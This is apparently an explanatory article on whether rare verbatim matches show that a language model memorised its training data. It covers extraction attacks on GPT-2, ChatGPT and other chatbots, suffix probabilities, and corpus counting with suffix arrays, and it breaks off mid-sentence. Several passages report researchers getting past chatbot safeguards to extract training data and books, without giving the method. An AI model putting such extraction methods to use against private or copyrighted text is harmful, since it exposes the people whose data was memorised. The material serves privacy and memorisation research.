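# Rare text matches as evidence that a language model memorised its training data

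## What a rare match is supposed to show

Language models sometimes produce passages that appear word for word in their training data. Such a match can mean that the model memorised the passage, in the sense that its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) hold information about that particular text. But a match can also occur without memorisation, because any competent model of English will sometimes write "at the end of the day", whichever documents it was trained on. To tell these cases apart, researchers often count how many training documents contain the matching text. They commonly treat a rare match, one found in only a few documents, as a sign of memorisation. They often discard matches found in many documents as boilerplate, such as licences, cookie notices and page headers.

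Carlini (2025) writes in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* that the original motive for this work was privacy. For example, if a hospital trained a model on patient records and released it, an attacker could query the model for someone's medical history. Lawyers in copyright disputes now cite the same experiments, to Carlini's discomfort. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) gives GEMA v. OpenAI as a case in which the court relied heavily on computer-science findings.

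### Training, memorisation and extraction

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of those next-token probabilities:

$$\Pr(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Training adjusts a language model's weights to raise the probability it assigns to the documents in the corpus. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, observe that the optimal solution to this task is to memorise which token follows every prefix in the training set. Large models fall well short of that, and on average they predict unseen text almost as well as text they trained on. They still memorise some passages, and the paper's attack recovered hundreds of these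 from GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Many people had concluded from the average results that such models leak nothing about individual documents.

A long passage can have a low probability and still be probable enough to suggest memorisation, because the probabilities of its tokens multiply. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*: if a model gives 90% probability to each of 50 tokens in a row, the whole run has a probability of only about 0.5%, since $0.9^{50}\approx 0.005$. Models are rarely that sure of ordinary prose, so a 50-token run that comes out once in a thousand attempts already looks unusually probable. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) say that a model has memorised a training text when it gives that text unusually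 high probability, and they use comparable text from outside the training data to establish what is usual.

Extraction, a narrower concept, means getting a model to output text that it memorised. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025) treats memorisation as a property the model has once training ends, and extraction as something that happens later, when it produces output. The paper reserves "extraction" for cases where a user is trying to get the text out, and calls the general case "regurgitation". Its imperfect analogy is Google Books. The database holds complete scans, but Google permanently withholds one snippet on each page and one page in ten from searchers, so some of the stored text never comes out. The gap between memorised and extractable text can be large. Using a calibrated test on Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and colleagues found evidence that the model had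 memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out verbatim within 100,000 attempts.

So a failure to extract a text is poor evidence that the model did not memorise it, or even that the text was absent from the corpus. The definition of memorisation also varies between papers. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists nearly a dozen, including "discoverable" memorisation (the model completes a training text from its true opening) and "approximate" memorisation (the output may differ from the original by a limited number of edits). Most of these definitions do not refer to how often the text occurs.

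### k-eidetic memorisation

The definition that brought counting into the subject comes from Carlini and colleagues, and it has two parts. A string $s$ of length $N$ is *extractable* from a model $f_\theta$ if some prefix $c$ exists after which $s$ is the model's most probable continuation of that length:

$$s \leftarrow \arg\max_{s':\,|s'|=N} f_\theta(s'\mid c)$$

Nobody can search all long strings for the most probable one, so in practice a sampling method stands in for the maximum. The string is then *k-eidetic memorised*, for $k\ge 1$, if it is extractable and no more than $k$ of the training examples contain it. With $X$ standing for the whole set of examples, the second condition reads:

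$$|\{x\in X : s\subseteq x\}|\le k$$

For GPT-2, an "example" was one whole webpage, so the formula counts the pages that contain a string and ignores repeats within a page. This makes the name "eidetic" a little misleading, because eidetic memory is the ability to recall something after seeing it once. Among the strings that the paper lists as $k=1$, one 87-character string occurs 10 times on its single page, and a 40-character string occurs 311 times on its page.

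*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* grades memorisation by the number of training documents that contain a string, as a workable way to separate unintended memorisation from kinds that are harmless or even necessary. A model has to memorise how to spell common words. GPT-2 was also drawing on memory, in some sense, when it continued "My address is 1 Main Street, San Francisco CA" with 94107, a correct zip code for the city, but few people would object to that. Copying a private individual's name and phone number from a handful of pages is more objectionable. The paper gives no value of $k$ at which harm begins. It also leaves length out of the definition for simplicity, while granting that memorising a longer string is worse.

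In this definition, extractability shows that the model "knows" the string, and the count $k$ measures how troubling that is. The inference from rarity also uses the count as evidence that memorisation took place at all, and nothing in the definition supports that use.

The extractability condition also has a flaw, which Carlini and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote. Many models will repeat a sentence when asked to, so any string can pass as extractable. Carlini and colleagues dealt with this by using only short prefixes. Cooper and colleagues later gave the "repeat after me" instruction to OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a model with public training data, on 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from outside it. The model repeated both sets at equal rates. A researcher who looked only at the first set, and kept the passages that appear only a few times in the training data, would have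 a list of "rare memorised text" that showed only that the model can follow an instruction to repeat text.

### From a low count to memorisation

Written out in full, the inference has five steps. A span here is an unbroken run of tokens.

| Step | Work that tests it |
|---|---|
| 1. The model output this span. | Recording how the text was obtained, and ruling out words that the prompt supplied |
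| 2. The span is in the training corpus. | Searching the corpus under a stated rule for what counts as the same text |
| 3. Few documents contain it. | Counting documents, and looking for near-duplicates that an exact search misses |
| 4. So the model is unlikely to have produced it from general knowledge of the language. | Setting a minimum length, and running the same procedure on text the model cannot have seen |
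| 5. So the model memorised it. | Comparing document counts with independent measurements of memorisation |

Discarding common matches also assumes that a high count means the model did not memorise the text, or did so only in a trivial way. This assumption does not follow from the five steps, even if all of them are sound. It needs to be tested separately by looking at what the discarded matches contain.

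Anyone who can search the corpus can check the first three steps. The problem is the inference from step 3 to step 4. A low count shows that the text has few exact sources, but step 4 is about whether the text is hard to predict, and a text with few sources can still be easy to predict. For example, the sentence "The population of the town was 4,317 at the last census" may well occur in only one document. A model trained on a few thousand descriptions of towns could produce it without having memorised anything from that document, and only the figure would have to be right by chance.

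Inferring memorisation from a rare match is safe when the matching text is a random identifier. GPT-2 produced a 128-bit identifier, a long string of hexadecimal digits, that occurred in just one of its training documents. Knowledge of English or of the web doesn't help anyone guess those digits, so there is hardly any other explanation than that the model stored them.

Defences of the inference often treat these two cases as one by arguing against luck. Carlini writes, correctly, that the probability of GPT-2 producing its training text by random chance is "astronomically low". Cooper and colleagues, in their study of books, quote a stronger claim from Carlini, that when a sufficiently large and unique piece of training data comes out, the only possible explanation is that the model has stored it. (Carlini's own example was a photograph that an image generator reproduced from a person's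 name.) But the serious alternative to memorisation is predictability, because a good model's baseline, as Cooper and colleagues put it in the 2026 paper, is fluent, grammatical text. Uniqueness helps rule out predictability only if "unique" means hard to predict, rather than "in one document", a test the town's population also meets.

Models memorise repeated text more readily, so a low count gives less reason to expect memorisation, even though it is supposed to make memorisation the better explanation.

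### Three claims that a rare match may support

Suppose the match is good. It could still be evidence for any of three conclusions, which need different amounts of support.

The weakest claim that a rare match is used to support is that the text was in the training data. Anyone who can search the corpus can check this directly, and the text's rarity doesn't matter because one copy is enough. The claim has to be inferred only when the developer keeps the corpus secret. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that convincing a third party such as a judge takes a test with a known, low false-positive rate, meaning that it would seldom give a positive result for a text the developer had not used. Outsiders can't measure that rate directly for a large closed model, because they would have to retrain the model without the text.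 The researchers nonetheless accept the extraction of long passages as proof, on the assumption that a model would almost never reproduce at length something it had not trained on.

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) challenges the assumption that a model must have been trained on a string to reproduce it. The researchers deleted from a corpus the 50-token sequences that a model could complete from their first halves, then trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Many of these had near-duplicates still in the corpus, and when the researchers also deleted passages that overlapped only in part, the figure fell to about 1%. Cooper and colleagues object that a near-duplicate should count as training data, which would make these completions memorisation. That seems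 right about the content, but it doesn't support a claim that one exact string was in the corpus. The completions were also rather short, at 25 tokens each.

The five steps are meant to establish a stronger conclusion, that the model memorised the text. The text must have been in the training corpus for this to be true, but its presence there is far from enough to show memorisation, because models do not memorise most of what they train on.

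The most demanding conclusion is that the model took the text from this particular document. A count of one makes this tempting, since there seems to be only one suspect. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned the claim into something measurable. For a document $x$, they compare how well models predict it when their training set $S$ included it and when it did not:

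$$\mathrm{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in S}[M(A(S),x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\notin S}[M(A(S),x)]$$

Here $A(S)$ is the model that results from training on $S$, and $M$ is the share of tokens in $x$ that it predicts correctly. For each of three datasets, the team trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. A report printed in capital letters scored 0.65 because models that had trained on it predicted its tokens far more accurately than models that had not. Two articles about stock options, which a website had evidently filled in from a template, scored about 0.036. Each has its own company name and prices, so an exact search on a span that includes those details could easily return one document, even though leaving that document out of training made almost no difference to how accurately models predicted it.

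Carlini gives the same warning about exact counts, since a sequence that occurs verbatim once may have a million near-duplicates. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), whose tool *OLMoTrace* displays matching training documents beside a model's answers, tell users not to interpret those documents as having caused the output.

### Rare by which measure?

The word "rare" hides one more ambiguity. Besides a low count in the corpus, researchers use it for at least two other quantities.

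*OLMoTrace* ranks matches by what Liu and colleagues call span unigram probability. The tool calculates this by multiplying together each token's share of the whole corpus, which has about 4.6 trillion tokens. It keeps the spans with the lowest probabilities, about one for every twenty tokens of the answer, because long spans with uncommon words tend to interest users. The calculation ignores word order, so scrambling a sentence doesn't change its score.

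The remaining measure is low probability under another model. Carlini and colleagues looked for text that was much more likely under the largest GPT-2 than under a reference. The reference was either a smaller version of GPT-2 or the compression program zlib, which needs more bits to store less regular text.

A sentence from one of the stock-options articles shows how far the three measures can diverge. It gives the price at which an option contract can be exercised and the current bid for it. Suppose it has 20 tokens, 16 of them fixed by the template and 4 carrying prices, and that the exact sentence occurs in one document. By count it is as rare as a text can be. If each token makes up a thousandth of the corpus, the product of frequencies is $10^{-60}$, which also makes the sentence look extremely rare. But a second model trained on other articles from the template, and not on this one,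 might give 99% to each fixed token and one in thirty to each price token, so the whole sentence would have a probability of about one in a million. (These figures are made up for illustration.) That is $10^{54}$ times the product of frequencies, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the prices. The MIT software licence is common by count, occurring thousands of times on the web, but its product of frequencies is minute because it is long. The random identifier is rare by all three measures.

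Of the three, probability under another model comes closest to what step 4 requires, because it measures whether something other than the model under test could have predicted the text. The result depends heavily on the reference. A second model that memorised the same passage will make it look ordinary, and a crude reference will make ordinary text look surprising. In the GPT-2 experiments, ranking by zlib often turned up licences and news headlines with high document counts. It turned up only one random-looking string, compared with 13 and 10 when the smaller GPT-2 models were the reference.

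## Getting candidate text out of the model

The procedure researchers use to extract text from a model strongly affects whether the matches they find are rare or common. The clearest example is the attack that Carlini and colleagues ran on GPT-2. They combined three ways of generating text with six ways of picking out suspicious samples, and reported what each combination found.

### Generating text from GPT-2

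The largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote 200,000 samples by each of the three methods. Every sample was 256 tokens long.

In the simplest method, the model started with only the marker that opens a text. At each step it drew the next token at random from the 40 most probable ones, which is called top-$n$ sampling (most later papers call it top-$k$). The output was repetitive, and several hundred of the 200,000 samples were copies of the user guidelines of Vaughn Live, a video-streaming site.

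To get more variety, the researchers also tried changing the temperature, a number that divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. A high temperature raises the probability of unlikely tokens. But if it stayed high, the model would soon depart from any memorised passage it had begun, so they lowered it from 10 to the normal value of 1 over the first 20 tokens.

The remaining method gave the model 5 to 10 tokens of real web text to continue. These prompts came from Common Crawl, a public archive of webpages. OpenAI had instead collected GPT-2's training data by following links from Reddit, so the researchers expected little overlap between the two. Even a prompt that did come from a training document was too short to make up much of a match.

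### Why low perplexity mostly finds common text

Nobody can check 600,000 samples by hand, so Carlini and colleagues needed a score that would bring the likely cases to the top. They began with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text:

$$\mathcal{P}(x)=\Pr(x_1,\dots,x_n)^{-1/n}$$

The exponent adjusts for the number of tokens, so that long texts do not score badly just for being long.

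A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 100%. If it gave every token 5%, the perplexity would be 20. Training raises the probability of training text, so a sample with very low perplexity is a reasonable candidate for memorised text.

Among the samples generated without a prompt, this ranking found memorised text, such as the full MIT software licence. But the licences it found occur thousands of times in the training data, and the researchers thought that everything memorised in this first batch had probably appeared there many times. The closest thing to a privacy leak was a set of Twitter handles and email addresses belonging to well-known people.

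Many other samples near the top were not memorised. Most of these repeated one phrase, such as "I love you. I love you." Large language models often give high probability to this kind of repetition, although people hardly ever write it.

Carlini and colleagues used the phrase "trivial memorization" for output that is uninteresting because the text is so common. One of their examples is counting from 1 to 100. Perplexity can't separate such text from a rare passage that the model memorised, because the model predicts both well.

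### Comparing with a second predictor

To filter out common or repetitive text, the researchers compared GPT-2 with a reference that should predict such text about as well. One option was a second model trained on separate documents. They settled for the Small and Medium versions of GPT-2, which were trained on the same pages but have far fewer parameters and so, they conjectured, less capacity to memorise rare text. The score is the ratio of the two models' log-perplexities.

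Comparing with zlib does the same job more cheaply. Here the score is

$$\frac{\log \mathcal{P}(x)}{\mathrm{zlib}(x)}$$

where $\mathrm{zlib}(x)$ is the number of bits that the text takes up after compression. A low score is suspicious. "I love you" repeated for 256 tokens has a tiny log-perplexity, but it also compresses to almost nothing, so its ratio is unremarkable and it drops down the list.

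The fifth score compared a sample's perplexity before and after converting it to lower case, since a model that memorised a headline probably memorised its capitals too. The sixth was the lowest perplexity in any stretch of 50 tokens, which could help detect a memorised passage surrounded by ordinary text.

Three generation methods and six scores make 18 combinations. From the top thousand samples in each, the researchers picked 100, favouring the highest ranks and skipping near-copies. One of four authors then searched the web for each of the 1,800 samples and marked it as memorised if a non-trivial part of it matched a page exactly. OpenAI checked the results against the training data. In total, the researchers found 604 different memorised samples, about a third of those inspected.

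| Score used for ranking | Started from nothing | High temperature at first | Continued web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Ratio to GPT-2 Small | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Ratio to GPT-2 Medium | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Ratio to zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Lowest 50-token stretch | 33 | 28 | 58 |
| Ratio to lower-case version | 53 | 22 | 60 |

*Memorised samples per 100 inspected, from Carlini and colleagues.*

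The zlib ratio did best in every column, and reached 67% on samples that continued web text. Yet it still favoured common text, as 31 of the 172 memorised samples it found were licences or similar notices. This is probably because zlib shortens a text by finding strings that repeat inside it, and uses no information about other documents. It therefore compresses the MIT licence about as much as any other page of English, while GPT-2 predicts the licence almost perfectly, so the ratio flags it. GPT-2 Small had also trained on the licence thousands of times. When GPT-2 Small is the reference, the licence no longer stands out, which leaves more room at the top of the list for text that only the largest model memorised, including many of the random-looking strings.

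The share of rare matches in a collection therefore depends on the ranking score as well as on the model. Two researchers using different scores could attack the same model, count the documents containing each match, and form opposite impressions of whether it memorises rare or common text. In the GPT-2 collection as a whole, 35 of the 604 samples were random-looking strings, compared with 109 for news, 79 for logs and error reports, and 54 for licences and legal notices.

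### Strings from a single document

Those 35 samples included the 128-bit identifier that occurs in one training document. A Google search found it on three pages, so its count depends on the collection searched. Carlini and colleagues list nine random-looking strings that each appear in only one document, but every one occurs at least 10 times within that document. Training GPT-2 involved about 12 passes through the data, so even the least repeated string, which is 87 characters long, would have appeared about 120 times during training.

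Repetition of this kind is common on the web. One of GPT-2's training documents contains leaked emails from WikiLeaks, and because replies quote the messages they answer, a link sent once can occur tens of times. Repetition also affects what the model produces. In a test on Reddit links from a single page, GPT-2 produced the links that occurred often and missed the ones that occurred least.

The researchers found no match for some of GPT-2's suspicious outputs, including several working web addresses and a long encoded string that decodes to what looks like the path of an image file. They left the addresses out of their total. A procedure that relies on matches will miss such cases, however unlikely it is that the model guessed them.

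The attack also missed most of what GPT-2 had memorised, because the model reproduces a passage only if the prompt leads into it. GPT-2 did not reliably reproduce any of the 273 memorised samples that continued web text when given the same prompt again, but it did reproduce nearly all of them when given all the text before the memorised part. Small changes in the prompt could greatly affect how much it reproduced. When GPT-2 always chose the most probable next token, it continued "3.14159" with 25 correct digits of π, and "pi is 3.14159" with 799.

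### Starting from a true prefix

Later researchers often prompt the model with training text. In discoverable extraction, they take a passage from the training data, typically 100 tokens long, give the model the first half, and check whether it completes the second half exactly. They usually use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so each passage needs only one attempt and either passes or fails. Developers often publish results from this test when they release a model.

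In discoverable extraction, the researcher starts with the corpus, whereas the GPT-2 researchers started with output and looked for a match. The researcher can therefore know a passage's document count before the model produces anything, which makes the method well suited to testing whether the count predicts memorisation. However, the method needs text that the researcher knows, or strongly suspects, to be in the training data.

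Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, reserved the term "extractable" for text that an attacker can get out without access to the training data. They noted that many models could complete roughly 1% of their training data when given true prefixes, while the GPT-2 attack had verifiably recovered only about 0.00001% of GPT-2's. The gap could mean that true prefixes are far better prompts, or that the older attack had produced far more training data than anyone noticed, because people had to check its output by hand.

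### Checking a billion tokens by machine

Nasr and colleagues repeated an older attack on nine models with public training data, from the GPT-Neo, Pythia and RedPajama families. They prompted each model with five-token snippets of Wikipedia and had it write a billion tokens. They then searched the training data for the output and recorded a hit wherever at least 50 tokens in a row matched, a length they chose to rule out accidental overlap. They dropped degenerate hits such as blank space and lists of numbers.

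Between 0.16% and 1.44% of the output consisted of such matches. The 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo yielded about 365,000 different 50-token sequences, and the larger RedPajama model yielded 2.9 million. Sequences can overlap, so a 100-token passage can add 51 to the total. The second explanation was therefore mostly right: the older attack worked much better than its own results suggested, and checking the output was the bottleneck.

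Neither figure directly measures how much a model memorised. A model that wrote the same licence thousands of times would have a high rate of matches but reveal very little. Counting different sequences avoids that problem, but the total keeps rising as the model writes more. The largest GPT-Neo produced more than 30 million memorised sequences when it generated 500 times as much output. The early pace can also mislead, as the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia at first produced new memorised text faster than this GPT-Neo model, then slowed and fell behind.

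Nasr and colleagues compare estimating how many strings a model has memorised to estimating how many fish live in a lake by marking some and counting the marked ones in a second catch. That method works only if every fish is equally easy to catch, and a model is not equally likely to output every string it has memorised. If it most readily outputs the strings that were repeated most in training, the strings in a sample of its output will have higher document counts, and so be less rare, than its memorised strings as a whole.

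OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's training data secret, so Nasr and colleagues merged several public web collections into nine terabytes of text and searched that instead. In normal use, the chatbot seemed to have memorised almost nothing. Once they got past its safeguards, it produced training data about 150 times as often, and they recovered more than ten thousand examples for $200 worth of queries. They could count the documents containing each example only in the substitute collection, and the number in OpenAI's own corpus could be higher or lower.

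### The probability of a suffix

A single pass-or-fail attempt can miss text that the model would produce on the next try. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters. For the first 36 tokens of a 50-token suffix, the most probable token was also the correct one. The next correct token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose the wrong token and never returned to the suffix, although every later token would have ranked first if that choice had been correct. When the model sampled from its 40 most probable tokens instead, it had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix, or about one success in every six attempts.

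Hayes and colleagues therefore replace the verdict with a probability. If one attempt produces the suffix with probability $p_z$, then $n$ attempts produce it at least once with probability $1-(1-p_z)^n$. To make that probability at least $p$, one needs

$$n\ge\frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

In the Pythia example, 17 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing the suffix. The researcher can calculate the chance for a single attempt without generating any samples, by feeding the model the whole passage and multiplying the probabilities it gives to each correct token of the suffix. Hayes and colleagues checked this shortcut on 250 passages by generating a thousand samples for each, and the two methods agreed.

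The inference from rarity starts with the fact that the model output the span. Probabilistic extraction replaces that fact with the probability that the model would output the span, without requiring it to generate any text.

Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, extend the calculation to models that do not write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with gaps in a text and fills them over several rounds, often several tokens at a time. The researchers prove that using more rounds, with fewer tokens in each, raises the chance of recovering the missing text exactly, assuming that more correct context never makes a correct answer less likely. The extreme case is one token per round, which is how ordinary models work. In the researchers' tests, diffusion models leaked less personal information than ordinary models given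 the same prompts.

### Books from open models

Cooper and colleagues used suffix probabilities to map memorisation across whole books. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated the probability of the second 50 tokens given the first 50. They counted any probability of at least 0.1% as extraction. The study covered 200 books and 14 models with downloadable weights.

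Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, had memorised only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that was part of its training data. But the amount varied widely between books. Suffixes with a probability of at least 1% covered 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and those with a probability of at least 50% covered 43%. For Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, the figure at the 1% level was 0.38%, and most of the 200 books were closer to *Sandman Slim* than to *Harry Potter*. The researchers could give the model the first few words of *Harry Potter*, let it continue from its own output, and get a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book.

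The threshold of 0.1% turned out to be very cautious. In 2026, Cooper and colleagues compared four books with later books by the same authors, which Llama could not have seen. Apart from quotations of older works, no passage in the later books had a probability above $10^{-21}$, so probabilities far below 0.1% could already be evidence of memorisation. In practice, sampling will never produce a passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$, because a 95% chance of seeing it once would require about $3\times10^{21}$ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. Cooper and colleagues now reserve "extractable memorization" for text that is both more probable than comparable unseen text and almost certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts.

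Beam search can sometimes get a passage out with less computation than random sampling. It tracks several continuations at once and returns the most probable one it finds. Cooper and colleagues report that it can often recover, in a single attempt, a near-exact version of a suffix that random sampling would produce about once in a thousand tries. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) develops this approach. Where possible, its experiments pair text known to be in the training data with text that was not, because any "extraction" of the latter is a false positive.

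### Books from production models

Commercial chatbots are harder to study because outsiders can't search their training data and usually can't see token probabilities. Discoverable extraction also mostly fails, because a chatbot tends to reply to a passage instead of continuing it, even if the model memorised what comes next.

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four such models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers first had to get past safeguards. To score the output, they looked for stretches that matched the book exactly, joined neighbouring stretches with only a few differing words between them, and kept the blocks that contained at least 100 matching words.

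In the best run for each model, the researchers recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. The settings differed between models, so these figures can't be used to rank them. Most experiments on the eleven in-copyright books the researchers tried recovered 10% or less, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of two of them. The procedure still worked on some of the systems in December 2025, three months after the researchers had notified the companies, but newer models may behave differently.

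Exact searches can miss near-exact output. If the model produces a 100-word block that differs from the book by a few words, that block may not occur anywhere in the corpus, so the search would find no matches even though the model plainly memorised the passage. Searching for the exact stretches inside the block avoids this problem, but they may be much shorter, and short strings are weaker evidence.

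Ahmed and colleagues supplied nothing from the book beyond its opening, so their matches are hard to attribute to the prompt. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) criticises a less careful study, whose researchers prompted models with plot summaries of the passages they were looking for. A model can assemble a short match from the words of such a summary, and the researchers did not run their full procedure on books outside the training data to find out how often this happens. Such a match could easily be rare, since few documents are likely to contain any given sentence about a particular character, and the low count would make it look like stronger evidence of memorisation than it is.

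### Membership inference as a filter

Researchers who cannot search a secret corpus might hope to use a ranking score instead. Such scores, called membership inference attacks, use a model's probabilities to guess whether it trained on a given text. Researchers have invented many of them since the GPT-2 work. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) compared eleven on 1,000 passages that each occur only once in the training data of a GPT-Neo model.

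The model received the first 50 tokens of each passage and generated 20 candidate endings, and each score was used to select one. With the best generation settings tested, plain likelihood selected the true ending for 50.8% of the passages, compared with 50.1% for the zlib ratio and 51.0% for the best of the eleven scores. Nearly half of the selected endings were therefore wrong, even though the benchmark's designers had picked passages that were fairly easy to extract.

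The zlib ratio was the best score in the GPT-2 attack, where it only had to separate memorised text from loops and filler. Here the candidates are all endings to the same passage, and many probably compress about equally well, so comparing with zlib adds little. The scores were somewhat more useful for deciding whether to trust an ending already chosen by likelihood. At a setting that accepted 5% of the wrong endings, using likelihood accepted 37% of the right ones, while using the best score, which measures how much the true prefix helps the model predict the ending, accepted 41%.

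In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri apply membership inference earlier, while the model is still generating text. At each token, their method compares the model with a smaller reference model and favours the token to which the larger model gives an unexpectedly high probability. It recovered some ten-token suffixes in which greedy decoding would have got one or two tokens wrong. They describe about 90% of training sequences as partially memorised, meaning that the model ranks some, but not all, of the correct tokens first. That label seems too generous, because much of any text is predictable. A model would also rank many tokens first in a sequence it had never seen, and their measure doesn't distinguish the two cases.

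## Finding the match in the corpus and counting it

Once researchers have candidate text, they need to check whether and how often it appears in the training corpus. Reading through trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long, and a ready-made table of counts is practical only for very short strings. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a table of every five-token string in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would fill 28 terabytes, and that its size grows almost exponentially with string length. Researchers usually sort the corpus once instead, so that a program can look up any string much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

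### The suffix array

The sorted list is a suffix array. "Suffix" has a different meaning here from the one it has in extraction tests: it is everything from a given position to the end of the text. Take a corpus that consists of one sentence, "the cat saw the dog and the cat ran", and treat each word as a token. The sentence has nine suffixes, one for each starting position. In alphabetical order they are:

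| Row | Starts at word | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | and the cat ran |
| 2 | 8 | cat ran |
| 3 | 2 | cat saw the dog and the cat ran |
| 4 | 5 | dog and the cat ran |
| 5 | 9 | ran |
| 6 | 3 | saw the dog and the cat ran |
| 7 | 7 | the cat ran |
| 8 | 1 | the cat saw the dog and the cat ran |
| 9 | 4 | the dog and the cat ran |

The suffix array is just the middle column: 6, 8, 2, 5, 9, 3, 7, 1, 4. The computer doesn't need to store the suffixes, because each number gives the position in the text where one begins.

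Any string in the corpus is the beginning of at least one suffix, and sorting puts all the suffixes that begin with it next to each other. To count "the cat", the program finds the first row that begins with those words (row 7) and the last (row 8), so the count is two. The middle column shows where the two copies are, at words 7 and 1. If no row begins with the string, the count is zero and the corpus does not contain it.

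The search is fast because the program can compare the string with the middle row, discard the half of the list that cannot contain it, and repeat. Doubling the corpus adds only one comparison. For a few trillion tokens, about 40 comparisons are enough.

When a string is missing from the corpus, a single search still finds the longest opening part of the string that does occur. "The dog ran" does not occur in the toy corpus, but it would belong just after row 9, which shares its first two words. In a sorted list, no row can share a longer opening with the missing string than the rows on either side of its place do, so "the dog" is the longest opening part that the corpus contains.

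### Infini-gram

The infini-gram engine applies this method to real training data. It stores each token in two bytes and each entry of the suffix array in five, so the index takes up seven bytes per token. For RedPajama, a public dataset of 1.4 trillion tokens, the index came to about 10 terabytes and took about two days to build on a single machine with 128 processors. The engine counted a string's occurrences in 20 milliseconds or less on average, even for strings of 1,000 tokens. In the suffix array for one trillion-token corpus, 42 consecutive entries point to "Artificial Intelligence, A Modern", followed each time by "Approach", the last word of a textbook's title.

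Sorting needs the text in fast memory, so Liu and colleagues divide a large corpus into pieces, build an array for each, and add up the counts. They put a separator between documents so that a match can't run from one into the next.

The array gives positions in the text, and researchers find the document containing each position by searching a list of where each document starts. They get the occurrence count at once, but for the document count they have to trace every occurrence to its document and remove repeats. This takes longer the more often a string occurs, so it is easy for a string with five occurrences but slow for a licence with a million.

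The size of the index limits which corpora researchers can search. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduce it to 44% of the text's size by compressing a rearranged copy of the text and keeping only every 32nd entry of the suffix array. Their program recalculates the missing entries as needed. They indexed 46 terabytes, including three crawls of the web from early 2025, in the equivalent of 50 days on one machine. But queries are much slower, and counting a 1,000-character string in their 17-terabyte corpus takes 25 seconds.

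### How OLMoTrace finds and filters matches

OLMoTrace, the tool that displays matching training documents beside a model's answers, runs on infini-gram. It works with the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose training data is public, and searches about 3.2 billion documents. Tracing an average answer of 458 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds.

The tool first finds the maximal matching spans. For each position in the answer, it finds the longest run of tokens that starts at that position and occurs in the corpus, using the failed-search method described above. It then drops any run that lies inside another. Suppose a model trained on the toy corpus writes "the dog and the cat saw". The longest run from the first word is "the dog and the cat", and the longest from the fourth is "the cat saw". Every other run lies inside one of these two, so they are the maximal spans.

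OLMoTrace also does not let a span begin or end partway through a word, and it allows a full stop or a line break only at the end of a span. It therefore splits a page that the model copied word for word into separate sentences, so the length of the longest span can greatly understate how much the model copied.

Next, the tool keeps the spans with the lowest span unigram probability, the product of each token's share of the corpus. For an answer of $L$ tokens it keeps

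$$K=\lceil 0.05\,L\rceil$$

spans, where the brackets mean rounding up. An answer of 450 tokens gives 22.5, so the tool keeps 23.

For each of these spans, OLMoTrace retrieves up to 10 passages from the training data. Most maximal spans occur no more than 10 times, because extending a span as far as possible lowers its count. If a span occurs more often, the tool picks 10 occurrences at random. A span from 11 documents and a span from a million would therefore both show at most 10, so the number of documents displayed is not a count of the documents that contain the span.

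The tool then joins overlapping spans into one highlight and combines passages from the same document. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search-engine formula that here scores each document by the words it shares with the user's prompt and the model's answer. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the top-ranked documents, it rated 63% as relevant. The rest were off topic or only loosely related, even though every one contained an exact sequence of words from the answer.

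### Why the unigram score is not a test

Multiplying frequencies rewards length as well as unusual words. Suppose a span has five tokens, each of which makes up one in a thousand of the tokens in the corpus. Its score is

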